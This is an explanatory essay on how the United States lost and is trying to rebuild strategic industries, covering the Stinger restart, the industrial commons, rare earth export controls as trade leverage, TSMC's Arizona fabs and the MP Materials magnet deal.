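In April 2022, Raytheon's chief executive, Greg Hayes, told analysts that the Pentagon had not bought a Stinger missile in about 18 years and that some components were no longer on the market. The company would have to redesign electronics in the missile and its seeker, the part that finds the target (Selinger, 2022). Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that month that the Pentagon had "some obsolescence issues" to overcome, and Breaking Defense's *No easy answer for ramping up Stinger production, Pentagon No. 2 says* (2022) also mentions workforce problems. Raytheon called back retired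 engineers, who taught its employees from blueprints drawn up under the Carter administration (Defense One, *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production*, 2023).

Raytheon was already restarting the Stinger line when the war began, because the Pentagon had placed a $340 million order for a foreign customer in the summer of 2021, SpaceWar reports. Production of the rocket motors never left the country. L3Harris's *Aerojet Rocketdyne's Stinger Propulsion Contract* (2024) says that it moved from Virginia to the company's Camden plant in 2007, and that workers there had since made about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors to supply foreign buyers and extend the life of American stocks. An Army spokesperson told Janes that output should reach 60 missiles a month by 2025, 50 percent more than the rate at the time.

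The shortage of parts seems to have taken longer to fix than the shortage of people, because Raytheon could call on its retirees but a sensor component it needed was no longer made.

Offshoring differs from both cases because someone abroad keeps practicing the skill and usually gets better at it. A country that wants the industry back can therefore invite the foreign firm to build a plant, as Ohio did with Honda. But the home country also falls behind a rival that is still learning, whereas Raytheon only had to relearn what it had once known.

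### The industrial commons

When a company loses a skill, the loss matters more if other companies relied on that skill. Pisano and Shih use the term "industrial commons" for the suppliers, skilled workers and know-how that many firms in a region draw on but no firm owns. The term comes from the pasture where a whole village grazed its animals. In Harvard Magazine's *Q&A with Willy C. Shih*, Shih says that companies let such capabilities go because "they didn't matter to them individually at the time".

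Suppose a tool shop needs $2 million a year to stay open and has four customers who pay $500,000 each. If two of them move production to Asia, the other two must pay twice as much or the shop closes. If it closes, even a customer that never considered leaving has to find its tools elsewhere, probably in Asia. Pisano and Shih add that experienced staff leave the region as jobs disappear, and that students choose other subjects. They argue that the know-how does not easily reach people in other places, because much technical knowledge is tacit and spreads mainly when people change jobs, which they mostly do locally.

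The main example is the personal computer. In the late 1980s American brands began paying contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble circuit boards. The brands kept the designs and made no money on board assembly, so this looked safe. The contractors had thin margins and wanted better-paid work, so they offered to assemble larger parts of the computer, then all of it, and then to manage the supply of components. They then took over the detailed engineering. By 2009 they were designing and building nearly all Windows notebooks.

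When a country stops making one product, it can also miss out on the know-how for related ones, as the US did with batteries. Andy Grove, who had run the chipmaker Intel, argues in *How America Can Create Jobs* (2010) that an invention matters only once a company has scaled it up, which means working out the design details, making the product affordable, building factories and hiring thousands of people. What companies learn while scaling up prepares them for the next product. American firms stopped making consumer electronics around 1980, so they did not supply the batteries for those devices. Asian firms did, and went on to make batteries for laptops and then for electric cars. Grove calls this a broken "chain of experience" and doubted that American battery companies would ever catch up. The battery of General Motors' Chevrolet Volt, the car's most valuable component, came from South Korea.

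Grove's figures are about jobs more than skills. He counted about ten workers in China for every Apple employee in the United States, and found the same ratio at Dell and the disk-drive maker Seagate. Vivek Wadhwa's Bloomberg Businessweek article *Why Andy Grove Is Wrong About Job Growth* attacked Grove's proposal to tax the products of offshored labor, but Wadhwa agreed that American industries were losing the knowledge of how to get from prototype to mass production.

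Pisano and Shih argue from cases, and they chose cases that fit their argument. Some of their warnings have not held up. They thought American solar companies such as First Solar were at a big disadvantage in thin-film panels, because the skills for depositing thin films had moved to Asia with chipmaking, but First Solar became the largest American panel maker. They also thought the software industry was following the same path as notebook computers, as Indian contractors moved from routine coding to system design. American software companies have since grown enormously. Their account of a commons is sounder than their list of industries lost or at risk. They also point out that foreign-owned companies can support a commons as well as domestic ones can, and cite the American plants of Toyota, Honda, Nissan and BMW.

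### Does innovation follow the factories?

Pisano and Shih describe the last part of the decline as a chain reaction. Engineers who improve production methods need daily contact with a factory, so a company loses their skill when it loses the factory. It then cannot develop new production processes, and without those it cannot develop new products. If this is right, we would expect firms and countries that offshore to innovate less.

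In *Design for Location?* (2010), Erica Fuchs and Randolph Kirchain studied the parts that send signals through fiber-optic cables. In the older design, workers joined a separate laser and other components by hand. A newer design put them on a single chip. Fuchs and Kirchain used production data from firms to model the cost of making each design in the United States and in developing countries in East Asia. In the United States the single chip was cheaper because it needed less labor. In East Asia, low wages made the old design cheaper still, so a company that moved there had no reason to continue with the new one, even if it would have been the better technology in the long run. The company's engineers still knew how to make the new chip, but it was no longer the cheaper choice.

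The national evidence is mixed. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson, Gary Pisano and Pian Shu, matched patents to publicly traded American companies. It found that companies that faced more Chinese competition produced fewer patents and spent less on research, and their sales and profits fell. The drop in patents appears only after adjusting for two industries: computers, where patents and Chinese imports were both rising fast, and chemicals, where patents were falling although imports were low.

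In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen had found the opposite in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. Firms more exposed to Chinese imports patented more, bought more computers and became more productive, and workers moved toward the more advanced firms. To test whether the imports caused these changes, they used the removal of import quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization. Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau re-examined the study in 2021 and found the patent result fragile, so the American finding now looks more reliable.

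Neither study directly tests the chain reaction, because both measure competition from imports. A company that loses its market to a Chinese rival has less money for research, whether or not its engineers work near the factory. A company that offshores production still sells the product and may have more money for research than before, so a fall in patents among firms hurt by imports cannot show what happens to firms that offshore.

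### Designing chips without making them

The strongest evidence against the chain reaction is the chip industry. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, makes chips that other companies design. Many of its largest customers are American "fabless" firms, which own no fabrication plants. Nvidia, whose processors run most AI systems, has never had one. AMD gave up its own in 2009, the year Pisano and Shih published their article, and later took a large part of the processor market from Intel, which had kept its factories. Apple began using processors of its own design in 2010. Pisano and Shih had called Apple the standout exception among American computer makers and asked how long it could go on designing in the United States, which it still does seventeen years after their article.

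Pisano and Shih listed fabless chips as "already lost", meaning that the United States could no longer manufacture them. They were right about the most advanced chips. Their larger claim was that design would be lost too, but this has not happened with chips.

Chip designers can work far from the factory because they can follow written rules for what it can make. In the late 1970s Carver Mead and Lynn Conway developed simple rules for laying out a chip, such as how wide a wire must be and how far from the next, and the Pentagon's research agency then paid for a program that spread the method. A chip factory today gives its customers a detailed set of such rules, with models of how its transistors behave, so engineers in California can test a design in software before a factory in Taiwan starts making it. Most products have no equivalent. Pisano and Shih noted that designers of notebook computers,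 for example, must talk to the factory constantly about how the parts will fit together.

Pisano and Shih later built this difference into their theory of when manufacturing is critical to innovation, which they set out in a chapter of *Producing prosperity* (2012) and in an article of the same year (reposted by The Made in America Movement, 2016). In their theory, the answer depends on how completely a designer can specify a product without knowing the production process in detail, and on how quickly that process is changing. They count advanced chips among the products whose process changes fast but whose design can stay separate from production. For biotech drugs and new kinds of display, where the production process largely determines the product, they expect research to suffer when production leaves.

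This revision saves the theory but narrows it from a general law to a claim about certain industries. Design and manufacturing are also less separate at the leading edge, where Apple and Nvidia work with TSMC's engineers for years before a new process is ready. Success in design did not preserve manufacturing skill. In the early 2020s, American companies accounted for about half of the world's chip sales, but no American-owned factory could make the most advanced processors they designed.

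## When does dependence on a foreign supplier become leverage?

Buying abroad becomes strategic dependence only under certain conditions, which scholars of trade and power have tried to identify since the 1940s. The United States imports almost all of its coffee, but a government that threatened to withhold it would gain little. Dozens of countries grow coffee, a roaster can change suppliers in weeks, and any country that stopped selling would lose a large customer. Americans spend far less on magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals whose processing China dominates. Yet when China withheld some of these materials in 2025, the United States made concessions to restore the supply.

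### Who loses more when trade stops

Albert Hirschman worked out several of the conditions under which dependence becomes leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He described an "influence effect", in which a country that can stop trading with another gains power over it. That power is greater the more the other country gains from the trade, and the longer and more painful the trade would be to replace.

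Albert Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with southeastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports and supplied more than half of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's trade. Both countries gained from the trade, but ending it would have severely damaged Bulgaria's economy and had little effect on Germany's.

The same reasoning applies to a single product. Suppose a plant builds 1,000 cars a day, worth $40,000 each, with $100 of magnets in each car. A magnet maker that stops deliveries loses $100,000 of sales a day. Once the plant runs out of magnets, it loses $40 million of output a day, 400 times as much. If it holds six weeks of stock and needs 18 months to test and approve another supplier's magnets, it faces more than 16 months without production. If it already had an approved second supplier, it might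 lose almost nothing. The magnets cost $100 per car in both cases, so a part's price is a poor guide to how much a cutoff would hurt the buyer.

Hirschman wrote about a government that controlled its country's traders. A private company has little reason to refuse a paying customer, so leverage also depends on a government able and willing to stop the sale.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

"Weaponized Interdependence" (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments can gain leverage from commercial networks. New users join the network that already has the most users, so money, data and goods come to pass through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs to save money, but governments with authority over them can use them for political ends. A government can shut others out of a hub, which the article calls the chokepoint effect, or learn what others are doing from the information that passes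 through it, which the article calls the panopticon effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a situation where one party's place in a network lets it get better terms from the others.

Their best example is SWIFT, the system through which banks send one another payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, which made it a much larger chokepoint than the one the banks had tried to avoid. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks on the orders of the European Union, which was under American pressure.

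To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a government also needs domestic institutions that let it control the hub. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could make internet companies hand over data but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off the internet. A government that can cut off access, as Washington could with the AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, can use the hub without owning it.

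Farrell and Newman exclude commodities such as coffee, which many suppliers sell and which need no shared infrastructure. They also distinguish network power from an older kind of dependence, in which one country relies on another for a good and has no substitute. Dependence on China for rare earths began as the older kind. In its October 2025 rules, China tried to add network power by claiming authority over sales between other countries.

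Together, these accounts imply that leverage requires few suppliers, no quick substitute, a buyer who would lose more than the seller, and a government able and willing to interrupt the supply. China met the last condition for rare earths much more fully in 2025 than in 2010.

### How the United States gave up its lead in rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the earth's crust but hard to separate because they are chemically similar. Permanent magnets account for about 95 percent of rare earth consumption by value, according to a 2026 briefing by the International Energy Agency (IEA), *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The strongest magnets combine neodymium with iron and boron, and many contain a little dysprosium or terbium, which helps them stay strong when hot. Electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and missiles use these magnets.

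From the 1960s to the 1980s, most of the world's rare earths came from the Mountain Pass mine in California. General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo Special Metals independently invented the neodymium magnet in the early 1980s, and General Motors set up a subsidiary, Magnequench, to make the magnets in Indiana.

In 1995 General Motors sold Magnequench, its magnet business, to investors including two Chinese companies with ties to the state, and the US government allowed the sale. Within about a decade the new owners had closed the original plant and a second Indiana plant, which had made magnets for guided bombs, and moved the work to China. The sale explains only part of how the United States lost the magnet industry, although people often describe it as the moment of loss. Magnequench mainly made a magnetic powder that manufacturers bond with plastic. The strongest magnets are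 sintered, which means they are made by pressing powder and heating it until it fuses, and Sumitomo of Japan had led in that method.

Mountain Pass declined at about the same time. Its owner stopped refining there in 1998, after pipes had leaked radioactive wastewater into the desert, and stopped mining in 2002. At Chinese prices, the mine could not have earned back the cost of fixing the site. Chinese rare earth producers worked under looser environmental rules, and the country's largest deposit, Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, also yields iron ore. By 2010 China mined well over 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

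### China and Japan in 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later, Japanese traders reported that Chinese customs officers had stopped shipments of rare earths to Japan. Japan released the captain within days of those reports, but shipments did not return to normal until late November.

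Whether this was an embargo is still in dispute. The Chinese government denied ordering one, and the political scientist Iain Johnston later found no uniform drop in imports across Japanese ports. China had also cut its export quota for the whole world by about 40 percent in July, before the collision, so Japanese buyers would have run short anyway. Japan was under other pressure too, including China's detention of four Japanese employees of a construction company. Japan's release of the captain is therefore weak evidence that withholding rare earths worked.

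The market's response is better documented. Prices of several rare earths rose about tenfold by the summer of 2011 and then fell for years. Eugene Gholz's 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations found that users had many ways around the shortage. Some used less or recycled more. Smugglers evaded the Chinese quota, and exporters shipped lightly processed alloys that it did not cover. Mines outside China, including Mountain Pass, opened or reopened.

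Japan used public money to diversify its rare earth supply. A state agency and the trading company Sojitz invested $250 million in Lynas, which was opening a mine in Australia and a refinery in Malaysia, in return for a long-term supply. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. The IEA reports that Japan's total demand is now 30 percent below its 2010 level because of policies the government developed with industry. However, Japan still depended almost entirely on China for dysprosium and terbium.

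In 1978 Hirschman criticized his own book for missing this kind of reaction. He wrote that a dependent country pays much closer attention to the relationship than the dominant country does, and may work harder to escape it than the dominant country works to maintain it. The use of leverage in 2010 gave Japan a reason to escape, which weakened that leverage against Japan.

The United States, the European Union and Japan also took China to the World Trade Organization in 2012 and won in 2014. China dropped its export quotas and export taxes in 2015. The ruling came almost four years after the shortage, too late to help any factory that had run out of material in 2010. In 2025, governments could not count on even a late remedy, because the WTO's appeals body had stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked appointments to it.

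### April 2025

By then China's hold had moved to later stages of production. The IEA gives these shares of world output for the rare earths used in magnets:

| Stage | China's share in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Mining | 60% |
| Refining | 91% |
| Sintered magnets | 94% (about 50% in 2005) |

New mines have reduced China's share of rare earth mining, but the metals still have to be separated and made into magnets. The United States mined more than a tenth of the world's rare earths in 2024, but the owner of the Mountain Pass mine sent much of its output to China for refining.

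China also had better legal tools. An export control law that took effect in December 2020 let the government require a license for each shipment and ask who would use the goods. Since late 2023, the government had banned the export of technology for making rare earth magnets.

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licenses for seven of the heavier rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to exports to every country, and officials approved licenses slowly. In May, China's magnet exports were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, and those to the United States were 93 percent lower.

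The first known stoppages came within eight weeks. Ford stopped making the Explorer at its Chicago plant for a week in May. Suzuki stopped building most versions of the Swift in Japan on May 26. In early June the European association of car parts makers said that several of its members' plants and production lines had shut down. The IEA says other carmakers had to run their plants below capacity. Most of these factories lacked only a few dollars' worth of material per car.

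The licenses also gave China information about foreign buyers. Foreign companies complained that Chinese officials asked applicants for production details and customer lists. Officials can use the answers to learn which factories depend on which magnets, and so where a future cutoff would do the most damage.

Washington responded in late May by restricting sales to China of chip design software, ethane and parts for airliner engines. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up the licenses and the United States lifted those restrictions. In July the United States also let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement on magnets. American officials had previously refused to bargain over controls on advanced chips, which they treated as a matter of national security. This reversal is much clearer evidence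 of leverage than anything from 2010.

### October 2025 and the truce

On October 9, 2025, China added five more elements to the list and extended its controls to companies anywhere in the world. They would need Chinese permission to trade parts that contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare earth technology. A Korean company selling an electric motor to a German one could have needed a license from Beijing. The United States had long applied a similar rule to foreign-made chips. Baskaran (2025) pointed out in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the rules covered goods with only a trace of Chinese material and strengthened China's position just before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping.

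Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. When the two presidents met in South Korea on October 30, China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

On November 9, 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended the suspension by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licenses still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Later in November, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. A ban on sales to American military users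 remains, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

China has restricted magnet sales to some countries without cutting off the rest of the world. In *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, Hsiao (2026) found in customs data that these exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, although sales to the United States were held down and sales to Japan have faced new limits since January. Because most customers can still buy from China, they have less reason to pay for a substitute. The limits on Japan also show that its fifteen years of diversification had softened the effect of a cutoff without making one pointless.

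Buyers outside China pay more because of its export controls, even when the goods arrive. The IEA's 2026 outlook for critical minerals reports that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. It also finds that China's share of refining has fallen slightly, with new projects in the United States and more production in Malaysia. Each time China restricts exports, such projects become easier to finance, though they will take years to make much difference.

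### Why the United States was still exposed

In April 2010, months before the trawler incident, the Government Accountability Office warned Congress that rebuilding an American rare earth industry could take up to fifteen years. China imposed its export license requirements in April 2025.

Falling prices undid much of the early response. Molycorp, which had reopened Mountain Pass, borrowed heavily while prices were high and even bought the company that had absorbed Magnequench. It went bankrupt in 2015. China's defeat at the WTO probably hurt such companies, because the end of the quotas brought more cheap Chinese material onto the world market. Lynas also came close to failing, but its Japanese lenders eased its loan terms. Molycorp had no comparable backer. Some American officials also thought the problem was nearly over. In 2012 the Pentagon told Congress that domestic production could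 meet most defense needs by the following year.

Individual companies had little reason to find a second source on their own. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare earth prices would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, so a carmaker could easily have paid more for magnets from outside China. But a second source would have raised costs every year and helped only in a crisis. Many companies also bought finished motors and did not know where the magnets inside came from. The Pentagon has the same difficulty. Four minerals whose supply China dominates go into more than 28,000 components of nearly 1,400 American weapons systems, according to The Star's *Pentagon’s tougher China mineral rules risk disrupting US weapons supply* (2026), and stricter rules against Chinese material could now delay the weapons.

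A stockpile would have been cheap compared with the losses from a cutoff. The IEA estimates that one covering a year of exposed rare earth imports for every country outside China would have a net running cost of about $200 million. It also estimates that full enforcement of China's controls would threaten $6.5 trillion of production a year. The true loss would be much smaller than the value of the output at risk. But if the stockpile prevented a loss of even a hundredth of that value, it would be worth having if the chance of a cutoff were above 1 in 325 a year. The US government once had a stockpile of rare earths, but it sold the material in the 1990s, while the Mountain Pass mine was still open.

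## How hard is it to bring a lost industry back?

Since 2020 the United States has tried to rebuild two industries it had largely lost, advanced chipmaking and rare earth magnet production. By December 2026 a plant in Arizona was making advanced processors in large numbers, but the most powerful ones still had to go to Taiwan for finishing. The magnet effort started later and is further from its goal.

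### The decline of American chipmaking

Factories in the United States had 37 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990, 12 percent in 2020 and 10 percent in 2022, the latest year counted in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group. American capacity grew by 11 percent between 2012 and 2022, according to SIA's *New Report Projects Positive Impact of CHIPS Act, but Challenges Remain*, but other countries' capacity grew much faster. In 2022 the United States had none of the world's capacity for processors below 10 nanometers, the most advanced kind, according to SIA's *America Projected to Triple Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity by 2032* (2024).

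SIA (2020) blamed the decline in US chipmaking mostly on rival governments, which offered large incentives when Washington did not. SIA was lobbying for subsidies at the time, and the decline had other causes. Japanese competitors drove most American firms out of memory chips in the 1980s. Newer fabless companies built no plants, and advanced plants became so expensive that only a few companies in the world could afford one. Intel was the last American company making the most advanced processors, and it fell behind when its 10-nanometer process arrived about three years late.

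Congress responded in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion. Of this, $39 billion was for building and equipping plants and $11 billion for research run by the Commerce Department. The act also gave companies a 25 percent tax credit on their investments in chip plants, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. Intel won the largest grant, about $7.9 billion, and TSMC won $6.6 billion. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

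SIA credits the CHIPS Act with encouraging nearly $450 billion of private investment. In 2024 it forecast that the American share of world chipmaking capacity would reach only 14 percent in 2032, compared with 8 percent without new incentives. TSMC has since promised much more investment, so the forecast may prove low, but other countries are adding capacity too.

### TSMC in Arizona

In May 2020, TSMC announced its first Arizona plant, a $12 billion project due to begin production in 2024. According to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), the company had already opened a plant in Camas, Washington, in the 1990s, expecting costs close to Taiwan's. It took four years to bring operations under control, and profit margins stayed 20 to 25 percent below those on the same products in Taiwan. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later called the American effort to bring chipmaking home "a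 very expensive exercise in futility".

TSMC began building its chip plant near Phoenix in 2021. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025 and brought in technicians from Taiwan, saying it could not find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment. Arizona's building unions accused the company of using the shortage as an excuse to hire cheaper foreign labor, and the two sides reached an agreement that December. TSMC had also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

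The plant reached volume production in late 2024, earlier than the revised date and about three and a half years after construction began. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reports nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two in Taiwan, but the five-year figure must count from around the announcement.

In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that its early yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than in comparable Taiwanese plants. Patel and colleagues explain that the comparison favored Arizona. The process had already run in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, and the early Arizona chips were small, about 100 square millimeters, while Taiwan was making Nvidia processors nearly eight times that size. A speck of dust ruins one chip wherever it lands, so a wafer cut into many small chips loses a smaller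 share of them. By July 2026 Arizona's yields matched Taiwan's, according to Phoenix city officials quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026).

These yields are still impressive for a new workforce. TSMC moved a working process to Arizona, along with people who knew how to run it, so the plant did not have to relearn a forgotten one, as the makers of Fogbank did. The drawback is that the most advanced work starts in Taiwan and reaches Arizona years later. The process names below refer to generations of technology. N2 is newer than N3, which is newer than N4.

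| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N4 | 2022 | late 2024 |
| N3 | end of 2022 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| N2 | late 2025 | by the end of the decade (planned) |

The N3 date comes from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, transcribed by 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, and is slightly earlier than the company had planned. The N3 building was finished in 2025 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026), but TSMC still had to install the equipment and get it working consistently. Tools were due to go into the N2 plant in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on December 4, 2026, and gave no production date. At the ceremony, President Trump put the total investment at $365 billion, and TSMC corrected the figure to $265 billion.

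### What American production costs

Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, told CNBC in July 2026 that building a plant costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. The cost of the chips is harder to determine. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) estimated that processing the same wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, costs less than 10 percent more in Arizona than in Taiwan. Labor is much more expensive in Arizona but makes up under 2 percent of the cost, while equipment makes up more than two-thirds.

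A reader then pointed out that the firm's own cost model showed a wafer costing more than twice as much. The analyst, Hutcheson (2025), replied in *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact* that his 10 percent figure compared two hypothetical plants of the same size, built at the same time with the same equipment. TSMC's plants in Tainan are larger and older, so the company spreads its fixed costs over more wafers there and has already written off much of the equipment. The 10 percent figure is therefore closer to the cost gap Arizona might reach at full scale than to the current gap.

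TSMC can absorb the difference. It expected its overseas plants, which include one in Japan, to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the years after. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 2 points is roughly $3.5 billion. Its gross margin is still about 66 percent, and its American customers have few alternative suppliers. The Arizona business is already profitable. Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, cited by TrendForce, put TSMC's income from it at NT$14.6 billion, or about $460 million, in the second quarter of 2026.

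The profits of TSMC's Arizona plant are fragile while it has few suppliers nearby. Patel and colleagues describe an outage at a gas facility that the supplier Linde runs for the plant. Impure gas reached the production line, TSMC had to scrap wafers, and quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. In Taiwan, the company runs its own gas systems, and its managers boast that they can get anything they need within an hour. Most of its raw-material suppliers had not opened in Arizona by late 2025.

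### The steps that still happen abroad

Turning a finished wafer into usable AI processors requires advanced packaging, in which workers and machines cut up the wafer, join the pieces to memory chips and seal them together. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported that the first Nvidia GB300 processors came off the Arizona line in July 2026 and then flew to Taiwan for packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, had reported that month that Nvidia's other Arizona-made chips also went to Taiwan for packaging.

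TSMC began early work on its own Arizona packaging plant in 2026. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI processors need, came almost entirely from South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. Micron, the only American company that makes it, was building a memory plant in Idaho. Until packaging and memory production also move to the United States, a blockade of Taiwan would stop deliveries of the most powerful AI processors even if the Arizona chip plant kept running.

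### Magnets and the price floor

In July 2025, three months after China began requiring export licenses for magnets, the Defense Department made an agreement with MP Materials, the owner of the Mountain Pass mine. It had four main parts:

- The department bought $400 million of preferred stock. With warrants, which are rights to buy more shares, this gave it a stake of about 15 percent and made it the largest shareholder.
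- For ten years, it guarantees MP $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the two main rare earths in strong magnets. This was nearly twice the market price at the time.
- MP will build a second magnet plant, which the company calls 10X and plans to start up in 2028. It would raise MP's capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year.
- For ten years after 10X opens, the department will make sure that military or commercial customers buy everything it makes.

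The department also promised a $150 million loan for separating the scarcer heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium.

The price floor protects a new mine against a fall in prices after it opens, which a construction grant cannot do. Suppose the mine needs $80 a kilogram to cover its costs and repay its lenders, and the market price is $120. Once the mine opens, a dominant supplier can increase its output and push the price down to $60. Lenders know this, and they had already seen falling prices contribute to Molycorp's bankruptcy, so they may refuse the loan even if the supplier never cuts its price.

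The price floor guarantees MP at least $110 a kilogram. If the market price is $60 and MP sells 3,000 tonnes in a year, the government pays MP $50 a kilogram, or $150 million. If the price rises above $110, the government pays nothing, and once 10X is running it takes 30 percent of the excess. The floor also gives the dominant supplier less reason to start a price war, since it would lose money on its own sales without driving MP out of business.

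Under this arrangement, the taxpayer's bill depends partly on decisions made in China, and the guaranteed price gives MP less reason to cut its costs. The deal also favors one company over other American developers, and the government is now MP's largest shareholder as well as its guarantor. In February 2026 Vice President JD Vance proposed a broader alternative, a trading bloc in which allied countries would keep the prices of critical minerals above agreed minimums.

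Within a week of the agreement, Apple committed $500 million to buy American-made magnets from MP, with deliveries from 2027. MP stopped shipping its ore concentrate to China in 2025 and has a smaller magnet plant in Fort Worth, Texas, which General Motors had backed with a supply contract. In November 2026 the company posted an unexpected adjusted quarterly profit (Lazenby 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*). Because MP has a guaranteed price, the profit is weak evidence that it could survive at Chinese prices. Even with 10X at full output, Chinese plants would make well over twenty times as many magnets as MP.

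### What the tariffs did

In 2025 the Trump administration used tariffs to encourage reshoring, the return of production from abroad. It taxed imported steel, aluminum and cars, and in April announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on goods from almost every country. The Yale Budget Lab estimated that the average effective tariff rate rose from about 2.4 percent at the start of the year to about 17 percent by late autumn. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of the tariffs did not authorize them, and the administration turned to other laws.

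Manufacturing employment fell by roughly 100,000 during 2025, so the small recovery of 2026 has only brought it back to about where it started. Factory construction spending, as tracked by the Census Bureau, roughly tripled between 2021 and its peak in mid-2024, then fell through 2025. The timing suggests that the chip and clean energy subsidies Congress passed in 2022 did more than tariffs to set off the building boom.

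Research on the 2018 and 2019 tariffs shows how protection can fail to create jobs. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that in the more exposed industries, protection from imports raised employment by 0.3 percent, but higher material costs lowered it by 1.1 percent and other countries' retaliation lowered it by 0.7 percent. There is less research on how the 2025 tariffs affected jobs, but economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American consumers and companies, including factories that buy imported steel or machine tools, bore nearly 90 percent of the tariffs' cost that year.

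Supporters say that a factory takes years to build, so job figures this early prove little, and they point to the investments that companies have announced, of which TSMC's is their best example. A January 2026 trade deal lowered tariffs on Taiwanese goods and let chipmakers that build in the United States import some chips free of new duties. In July the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited that deal for TSMC's latest pledge. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei gave demand from American customers as the main reason and said the schedule "will depend on the market situation". Both explanations may be right, because a tariff threat can easily persuade a company that already needs more capacity to build some of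 it in the United States.

Critics answer that tariffs are a poor basis for a plant meant to run for decades when they change within months or a court can strike them down. MP, by contrast, has a contract that fixes its price for ten years.

### What sets the pace

Wei told investors in July that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. Spending more money can shorten parts of this. According to Patel and colleagues, permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, and legislation could change that.

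Skilled workers and nearby suppliers are harder to develop quickly. TSMC opened a plant in Kumamoto, Japan, in February 2024, less than two years after breaking ground, and began volume production at the end of that year. The project took less time than TSMC's Arizona plant partly because Kumamoto makes older, simpler chips. Japan had also kept many of the companies that supply chip plants with materials and equipment, and construction crews worked around the clock.

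Customers must also approve the new source. A chip designer has to test its products on a new line before it can sell them. AMD has validated one generation of server processors in Phoenix but has not said when it will make the next one there. Apple expects more than 100 million Arizona-made chips in 2026.

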